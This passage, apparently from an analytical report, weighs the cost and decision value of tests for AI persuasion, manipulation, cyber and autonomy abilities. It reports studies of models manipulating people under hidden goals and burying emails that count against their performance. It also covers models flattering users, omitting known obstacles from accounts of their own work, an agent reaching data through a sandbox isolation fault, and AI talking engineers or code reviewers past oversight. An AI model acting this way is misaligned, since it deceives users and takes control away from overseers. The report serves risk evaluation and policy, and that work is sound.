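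| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the version given only a hidden goal. Yet in these conversations the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs, petitions or donations.

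Manipulation may still work in some settings. On health, the version instructed to manipulate changed significantly more minds, though the researchers did not count tactics there. A total count can also hide differences between tactics. In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

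The count is also uncertain, because the automated judge was correct on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder set with many borderline cases.

Results for one subject did not reliably predict results for another. The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, and on health the version with only a hidden goal had no advantage. The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, persuaded more people than the other cards did, so the AI's smaller advantage on health doesn't necessarily mean people are harder to persuade about it.

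Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. On policy and health, people in India were less likely to strengthen their existing view but more likely to take an action such as donating. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show how much the AI itself added in each country.

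### The most manipulative model depends on the task

Even an institute that only wants to measure how often a model manipulates has to choose a task to measure it in. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 runs across six tasks. In one task, the model sold a product, sometimes a defective one, to a scripted buyer who asked five factual questions. In another, it argued for a false claim before three AI jurors.

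The researchers ranked the models on each of the first five tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, which is close to zero. The model that was most manipulative in the debate task was the least manipulative in the sale task.

The correlation between any single pair of tasks is weak evidence because only six models were tested. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation at least as far from zero as the −0.54 between debate and sales about three times in ten. The two scores also measured different things. The sales score was the share of false or misleading answers, while the debate score depended on how far the jurors' beliefs moved, which is closer to efficacy. But if models had a strong general tendency to manipulate, the average correlation across the ten comparisons should still have been well above 0.055. An institute should pick a task that resembles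 the danger it worries about, because a general score for manipulativeness may not apply to that danger.

The sixth task is the most relevant to overseers. The model sorted 20 emails for a product manager, with hidden instructions that messages on one topic would count against its performance. Zaman and colleagues then checked whether it buried those messages. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did. Llama 3.3 70B mishandled them about 20 percentage points more often than other messages, even when explicitly told never to let the topic affect how it handled them. Establishing that an email failed to reach the manager doesn't require a human participant, but this test cannot show whether a real manager would notice the gap.

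### Does the model agree to try?

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which the research organisation FAR.AI built to test whether models are willing to try to persuade users. The researchers instruct a model to convince a simulated user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions to calls for kidnapping. A separate model then judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

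The test measures attempts to persuade, whether or not the simulated user changes its mind, so it doesn't depend on that user being realistic. Kowal and colleagues argue that failed attempts matter too, because the same message might work on someone more vulnerable.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. On plainly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. However, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when it reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length.

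Akbulut and colleagues tested this same model on people. It was willing to argue for nearly anything, but when given only a hidden goal, it was no more persuasive than a set of cards on food supplements. The comparison is loose because the topics were very different, but it illustrates that a model's willingness to persuade is, on its own, weak evidence of its effect on people.

One group of statements concerns human control of AI, such as a demand that the user give the model full access to a computer system. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for statements in this group only 15% to 20% of the time, up from roughly zero in earlier models. For an institute worried that AI could manipulate its overseers, this figure is more useful than the near-perfect refusal rates on terrorism. But it only measures how models respond to open requests, and Kowal and colleagues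 acknowledge that a model that built trust and manipulated people on its own initiative would pose a different problem.

### Simulated people change their minds differently

If language models could stand in for people, an institute could estimate efficacy in an afternoon. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* with 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One reply in each pair had changed the original poster's view and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

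The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which is a problem in a test of manipulation. Their verdicts also agreed with one another considerably more than with people's, so averaging them would not remove the error.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave each of 391 British participants a simulated double with the same personal traits and starting opinion. With five of the six main models, the doubles' final opinions were close to the participants' on average. But the doubles changed their opinions more often and by smaller amounts than the participants did, and they failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. A simulation that replaces a few large changes with many small ones could give a badly wrong estimate of how many reviewers would change sides, even if its average is right.

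Ordinary simulated people can also be far too easy to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested a crude persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. This swayed them more than GPT-5's arguments did. Ranked against five leading models, the crude persuader came second with one kind of simulated person and first with another.

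Moore and colleagues built a better simulation that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. In this simulation, the crude persuader came last. The evidence that it resembles real people is still weak, because another language model judged the resemblance and the simulation predicted individual people's answers only slightly better than ordinary simulations did.

Simulated participants can also distort counts of manipulative tactics. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with language models, the share of manipulative responses rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% with only a hidden goal. Explicit instructions still produced the higher share. The researchers think the shares rose probably because the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation. They could also give the model more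 aggressive instructions when no real person would read the results.

A simulation can reproduce people's answers realistically and still misjudge how much a message changes them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models matched people's individual answers almost as closely as simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. An error of 9 points is as large as some of the persuasion effects in the controlled experiments on AI. The errors were largest for behaviour, partly because the simulated participants' actions followed their beliefs more closely than real people's do.

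Li and Ji also found that choosing the instructions that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases. Their three models were small and already old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better, but even the much newer GPT-5.5 agreed only slightly with people in Chen and colleagues' test. Hoq and Weninger (2026) had a more favourable result in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. Models reproduced the direction of several human effects, though not reliably their size, which may be good enough for choosing which messages to try on people first.

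### When a precise test is worth nothing

Suppose the institute from the earlier example can count tactics in a million messages without error. Suppose also that it would find frequent tactics in 55% of the cases where manipulability is high and in 45% of the cases where it is low (all these numbers are invented). Finding frequent tactics would then raise the probability of high manipulability only from 0.3 to 0.34, which is below the switching point of about 0.45. The test therefore has no value for dividing the defence budget, however many messages it covers.

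A refusal test can help a developer find out whether a model will write recruitment material for terrorists, because it directly measures the model's willingness. It also covers topics that researchers cannot try on human participants.

Automated tests are easy to repeat, so they are well suited to spotting changes between model versions. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the team told Google about its results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro then reversed the improvement. A small human experiment could easily miss a change between versions. Kowal and colleagues note that in Google's own early tests, the odds of changing someone's mind more than doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but there were too few data points to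 establish a difference. A sudden rise in a version's willingness to persuade or its use of persuasion tactics is a good reason to run a larger human experiment on it.

### What would make a cheap test a stand-in

To show that an automated test can replace people, researchers would have to run both the test and a human experiment on the same models, then check whether the test predicts which models influence people more, and by how much. They would need many more than six models, including some that nobody used to develop the test. If the decision concerns code reviewers, the human experiment should measure code reviewers' approvals. Google DeepMind has made this work easier by releasing all the materials for its human studies, as King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*.

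An institute can reject some simulations before recruiting any participants, such as those in which simulated people find a repeated sentence more convincing than an argument. A simulation that passes would still need new checks over time, especially if developers train models against it, since a model could learn tricks that work only on the simulation.

Validation can be worth the effort if the institute uses the test often. Suppose the institute thinks a simulation is equally likely to be right about real manipulability 60% or 80% of the time. Without validation, it has to treat the simulation as 70% accurate, which makes it worth 0.21 units in the earlier example. If the institute first learns the true accuracy from a human study, it can ignore a 60% simulation, which is worth nothing, and use an 80% one, which is worth 0.74 units. The average is 0.37 units, a gain of 0.16 per decision.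 Over ten separate decisions like this, the human study would be worth 1.6 units (again with invented numbers), provided the simulation is as accurate for new models as for old ones.

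## Which decisions have test results changed so far?

Even a cheap, well-validated test has no value if nobody acts on its results. Cyber tests have a much better record of prompting action than persuasion tests. In August 2026, a cyber test result led OpenAI to stop some of its research within a day. No developer is known to have held back a model because it scored too high on a persuasion test.

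### What cyber and autonomy tests measure

In a typical cyber test, researchers place a model in an isolated computer network with a hidden weakness and see whether it can break in. Scoring is easy because the model either gets the protected file or doesn't. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, requires testers to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. Slower checks, such as attacks by human experts, help confirm the result.

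Autonomy tests measure how much work a model can do without help. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needed:

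$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

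*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. Before METR added the harder tasks, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had also corrected a modelling mistake in March, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR's analysis treats as exactly known. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed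 by less than 10% in every variation.

If the same factor of 2.3 applied to the 27-hour figure, the true horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so an institute planning its defences for the next two years would probably choose much the same budget at either end of the range.

It is harder to say how well the horizon predicts work outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs are messier. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of the company's own work, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was twice the share in March, but far short of succeeding half the time on 27-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the horizon charts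 badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The gap between test performance and real-world performance may be smaller for cyberattacks, since an attacker can immediately check whether a break-in worked. But autonomy tests, like persuasion tests, clearly measure performance in controlled settings much better than performance outside them. Both kinds of test have this weakness, so it can't alone explain why developers act on some results and ignore others.

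### The Astra decision

OpenAI uses two thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

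Astra, then an unreleased model, was a test case for this rule. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The November entry comes from the safety report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
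| Night of 6 August | After a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI announced this, paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 18 August | OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
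| November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, rated both as Critical, and restricted access to versions that refuse fewer cyber requests |

OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, so this was a change of category as well as a higher score. In response, OpenAI introduced new security standards, which it said brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activities.

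OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra was Critical. The reasoning is the same as for a low switching point. Suppose the delay from adding safeguards does one unit of harm, and the safeguards would prevent 20 units of harm if the model were that dangerous (both numbers are invented). The safeguards are then worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 5%, so a test can justify them without establishing that the model is dangerous.

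Some of these steps would have happened without any test. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the Astra result, and the pause in July came before the Astra result. The steps most clearly due to the test are those specific to Astra, such as the strictest level of isolation and the monitoring of every use with tools. The test's value is the extra safety from those steps, minus the delay they caused.

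The incident also seems to have moved more staff to safety work than any single test. OpenAI's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and growth picked up significantly after the company's response to Hugging Face. An institute that wants to know what changes a defence budget should count real incidents as well as experiments.

OpenAI also did less than a strict reading of its 2025 rule might have required. It let work on Astra continue wherever the new controls were in place, and it later released models it had rated Critical. The threshold delayed the work and attached conditions to it but did not ban it, which is roughly what an institute should expect from a threshold at a company that wants to sell its models.

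Autonomy results have a less clear record. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is based on how much a model helps researchers, and Google's on how much AI development speeds up. Neither is stated in hours, so reaching a particular time horizon doesn't trigger either one. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for self-improvement, and the company responded by increasing monitoring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra was an outsider interpreting a report and a policy, whereas OpenAI both ran the tests on Astra and applied the rule, which makes a quick response much easier.

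### How persuasion lost its threshold at OpenAI

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its framework, published in December 2023. The others were cyberattack, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical on each risk, and could release it only if its ratings after safeguards were all medium or lower. To be rated critical on persuasion, a model would have to be able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

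OpenAI once tied persuasion tests to an action. But its recent models had reached only the medium level by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and that level required no action. That month, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and abolished the low and medium levels, explaining that these levels had not been "operationally involved" in its work.

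Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A severe risk is one that could kill or badly hurt thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Net new means that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools available in 2021.

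OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones they failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as ways to trace where content came from. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would replace the threshold with rules for how models should behave, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

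The argument is fairly good for mass persuasion and much weaker for the persuasion of overseers. The table shows how well each meets OpenAI's criteria, based on the evidence from the experiments and influence operations.

| Criterion | Persuading the public | Persuading an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path through elections exists but is hard to trace | An engineer opens an isolated environment, or a reviewer approves a hidden flaw |
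| Measurable | Opinion change in conversation, yes; reach, poorly | In principle, but hardly anyone has tried |
| Severe | Disputed | Depends on what the person controls |
| Net new | Partly: skilled people come close in one conversation but cannot hold millions | Partly: fraudsters already deceive employees, but not on an AI system's own behalf |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly not: most of the effect fades within months | Sometimes: approval takes minutes, and nobody can recall stolen model weights |

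OpenAI evidently still takes the manipulation of overseers seriously as part of other threats, but it has not set a level of human manipulability at which it would act. Its 2025 framework has a second list of risks, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's definition includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Another is the undermining of safeguards, including by deception. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also warned that a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that the resulting errors could survive human review.

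Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts disagreed about the new framework. Several praised OpenAI for its clearer risk categories, while some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many persuasion problems need a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI from doing its part. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, to assess the company's reasoning. o3's answer was that the reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that OpenAI should bring persuasion back at least as a research subject. A chatbot's assessment is poor evidence, but the suggestion was reasonable. OpenAI did the same with nuclear and radiological risks, which it also removed from its tracked risks but kept as research subjects.

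### Google, the European Union and Anthropic

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its own. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point where severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. Google still calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

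On paper, if a model reaches this threshold, Google must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before releasing the model to the public. The same process applies to cyber ability.

Google also recommends the same level of protection against theft of the model's weights for manipulation as for cyberattack. It doesn't go higher on manipulation because it thinks the harm would come more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Its reasoning on cyberattack is similar, since it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage there too. These are reasons against especially expensive security, and they don't imply that Google thinks manipulation matters much less than cyberattack.

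The bigger difference is that it is harder to tell whether a model has crossed the manipulation threshold. "Substantially" has no number attached, so people could disagree about whether the effects that Akbulut and colleagues measured qualify, given that the stakes in their experiments were a few dollars. Google's cyber threshold is also vague, but testers can at least point to a system the model broke into. In April 2026 Google added lower, earlier warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

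The European Union gives manipulation and cyber offence the same formal status. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, and it mentions high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it could cover the manipulation of an engineer who controls access to a model.

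OpenAI and Google both signed the Code, so OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation only a few months after removing it from its own framework. But each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, so the Code requires developers to assess manipulation without specifying what result should stop a release.

Anthropic was more cautious in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the abilities of its models. The company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said that the ability was not yet well enough understood to make commitments about it. This reason is more candid than OpenAI's, and it is an argument for more research. But if companies wait for good tests before they set a threshold, and researchers struggle to justify developing those tests because no threshold depends on them, there may never be either.

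### The flattering chatbot

Evidence about influence on users has changed a product at least once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained and shared examples, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

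No persuasion test played a part in this. Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, began to include tests for flattery in its release process, and said it would treat behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a launch.

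The withdrawal came three days after release, almost as quick as the response to Astra. This supports one of Google's arguments, that a company loses less by not testing beforehand when harm to the public builds up slowly and visibly, because it can correct the mistake after release. An institute should spend more on advance warning of irreversible harms. But the argument depends on users noticing the harm. They noticed gross flattery within days, but they would be much less likely to notice slightly one-sided arguments from a model, and the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment was designed to be hard to spot.

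The closest example of a persuasion test changing a model is Gemini 2.5, which improved after FAR.AI reported its results to Google. Gemini 3 Pro lost that improvement. No threshold had required the change, so Google was not obliged to preserve it.

### Does persuasion matter less, or has no one tied it to an action?

Persuasion tests may still be a good use of money despite this record. Judged the same way in April 2025, cyber tests would have looked like a poor one. OpenAI's framework from that month said that its evaluations had so far shown even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, to be incapable of posing severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. By then, years of cyber testing had given the company no reason to stop anything. OpenAI kept the threshold anyway, and it was still in place 16 months later when Astra came close to it.

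A test can be worth running for years before it changes a decision, as long as there is a fair chance that it eventually will. The lack of changed decisions so far is therefore weak evidence about how much persuasion matters. Persuasion tests will change nothing if models cannot manipulate people into doing anything terrible, and probably also if they can but no company has said what result would make it act.

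Some evidence suggests that AI persuasion of the public is less dangerous than AI cyberattacks. The effects of one conversation mostly fade, and few strangers reply to a chatbot. Society also has time to respond before an election, but not when a model exploits a flaw in a power company's network. For these reasons, it was sensible for OpenAI to react faster to Astra than to a medium score on persuasion.

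For overseers, the lack of a rule is the better explanation. OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous cyber ability. Nobody can rule out that a leading model could talk an engineer into opening an isolated environment, since hardly anyone has tested it. If OpenAI applied the same standard here, it would already have reason to act. Instead, findings in this area lead to less definite responses. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their own work, which could mislead a reviewer. OpenAI released both models with wider monitoring for misbehaviour, but it had not promised to do more if omissions reached a certain level.

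A rule for overseers can be simple. For example, a company could decide that if a model's messages raise the share of flawed changes that reviewers approve by more than ten percentage points (an invented figure), a second person who has not read the messages must also approve every change from that model. Ten might be the wrong number, but testers would know what to measure, and managers would know in advance what they would have to do after a bad result.

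## What does each kind of test cost, and how much does it tell?

A company would have to measure its reviewers before adopting a rule like this, and measuring them costs much more than running a new model through an existing set of hacking tasks. The cost depends mostly on who takes part and how small an effect the researchers want to detect.

### Paying people to listen and to argue

Paying members of the public is the cheapest part of a persuasion test. Hackenburg and colleagues paid them £12 an hour in their experiments on expert persuaders, or about £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation, while the human persuaders cost far more.

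| Persuaders | Pay per hour | Performance bonus, apart from prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top tenth |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | About £86 each |
| Elite debaters | £30 | About £159 each |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | About £267 each |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | None |

In every group except the random laypeople, the best four also shared £2,500 in prizes. The canvassers held 975 conversations about policy and 1,020 about a charity, with median lengths of 14 and 10 minutes. I estimate that this took about 400 hours and £56,000 in pay, excluding prizes and waiting time. The people they talked to earned about £5,000 for the same hours. An institute doesn't need canvassers if it only wants to know how much an AI model can sway people.

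The experiments also took a long time. The main fieldwork ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Before it began, 1,154 people spent three weeks competing to become the selected laypeople, and the debaters had three weeks' notice to prepare. Two ethics bodies had to approve the research, and the team had to build a website that paired strangers for live conversations.

A simpler test can be quick. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when it discloses that it is trying to persuade them. The researchers collected data from 1,500 people in the United Kingdom in six days. If each person spent 20 minutes on the study at £12 an hour, paying them would have cost about £6,000. But the researchers could reuse instructions and topics that had worked well in earlier experiments, while a first study of code reviewers would have to develop its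 own.

Ethics review costs little money, but it limits what a study can find out. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defensibly cause real harm to participants, so their experiments risked only small sums. They also had every participant watch a video about the study afterwards and pass a quiz on it. A study of reviewers would have to follow the same principle, for example by keeping the experiment's flawed code out of real products.

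### How many people are enough?

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give them an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. This chance is the test's power. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the expected effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

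The open conversation in the eight-week experiment by Kalla and his co-authors had an effect of 0.36, and the covert chatbot had one of 0.034. The table shows what it would take to detect effects of these two sizes, and one of 0.18, half the larger. The cost estimates assume 20 minutes per person at £12 an hour, or £4 each.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group | Both groups | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
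| 0.36 | 121 | 242 | £1,000 |
| 0.18 | 485 | 970 | £3,900 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 27,200 | £109,000 |
| 0.034, with a good prior measure | 4,900 | 9,800 | £39,000 |

The last row shows why researchers ask for people's opinions before the conversation as well as after it. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the first accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the differences between people in the second. Researchers can remove those differences from the comparison, so they need only 36% as many people.

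Repeating the covert experiment would take more than twenty minutes per person. If each person spent two hours on surveys and chats over the eight weeks, the 9,800 people would cost about £235,000 (also an estimate). The actual experiment had 3,160 people in three groups. If the groups were equal in size, and earlier answers predicted later ones just as well, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.07, twice the effect it found. That was still precise enough to show that the covert chatbot had a much smaller effect than the open conversation, which is the main thing someone needs to know when deciding how much to worry about it.

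Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget, schedule and recruitment platform allowed, rather than using a power calculation. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders. By the formula, 1,000 people per group are enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.13, so an institute looking for effects as large as theirs could recruit far fewer people.

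### Why precision is not yield

A larger sample doesn't necessarily raise a test's yield (its value for a decision), because it reduces random error but not the error that comes from testing the wrong people. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine as

$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{(\text{random error})^2 + (\text{transfer error})^2}$$

where transfer error is the typical difference between the effect on the people in the test and the effect on the people the institute cares about.

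Suppose an institute wants to know how far an AI model can shift its own engineers' opinions, but it tests members of the public. Answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, and the effect on engineers typically differs from the effect on the public by ten points, up or down (both numbers are invented). With 485 people per group, the random error is 1.8 points and the total error is 10.2. Testing 13,600 people per group would cost another £105,000 and reduce the random error to 0.3 points, but the total error would still be 10.0.

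If it tested 50 engineers per group instead, the random error would be 5.6 points, and there would be no transfer error as long as those engineers resembled the rest. Even at the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, an hour with each of the 100 engineers would cost £14,000. For this decision, that test would give a much better estimate than a test of 27,200 members of the public, which would cost almost eight times as much.

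### Paying for computing and for experts

An existing cyber test is cheap to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt. At that rate, the computing for a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each, would cost about $10,000.

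The table compares this with other published costs. The figures for general agent tests, which cover skills such as coding and web navigation, come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) and *EarlyEval* (2026). The figure for METR's test of AI research ability comes from The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

| Test | Amount of testing | Computing cost |
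|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | One attempt | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Cyber tasks from Irregular, AISI's partner | One attempt | From under $1 to nearly $100 |
| General agent tests | One agent on eight benchmarks | About $800 (median) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, a software test | One pass with the costliest of three models | Over $2,200 |
| General agent tests | 21,730 attempts by nine models | About $40,000 |
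| METR's AI research test | One attempt | Up to $10,000 |

Saving money on computing can make a model look safer than it is. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

Staff time is a larger expense than these sums suggest. METR makes about 1,000 attempts when it measures a model's time horizon. These could in theory finish in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to repair broken tasks and several people check suspicious attempts for cheating. When AISI had AI models look for weaknesses in its own computing environment, it spent less than £1,000 on tokens, but it needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important reports.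 The project also found a fault in the environment's isolation that let an AI agent reach data it had no permission to see. Secure test environments are therefore a continuing expense, because somebody has to keep checking them.

For autonomy tests, the human comparison can be the largest cost. METR's contractors average about five years of relevant experience, and METR has assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work in its AI research test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* gives $60 an hour for professionals who test networks by attacking them. At those two rates, paying three people to attempt each of 20 new 27-hour tasks would cost METR an estimated $97,000 to $243,000. Twenty-seven hours is the longest time horizon METR has reported for a public model.

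A model's attempts at the same tasks would cost much less. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their ability for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, or about $120 for a task that would take a person 27 hours at $150 an hour. Researchers are also finding ways to save on computing, such as the method in *EarlyEval*, which predicts an attempt's outcome before it ends. But cheaper computing won't help much if the main expense is people, and the human work becomes more expensive as models improve. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, so will the length of the tasks METR needs and the cost of paying people to be timed on them.

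Building the tasks takes expert time too. According to a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR's incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years of work. METR tried to get useful evaluations from AI models and failed, which suggests that the models can't yet take over the design work. Cyber tests can take less expert time because a break-in is a clear result even if nobody knows how long it would take a human.

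### How quickly do results go out of date?

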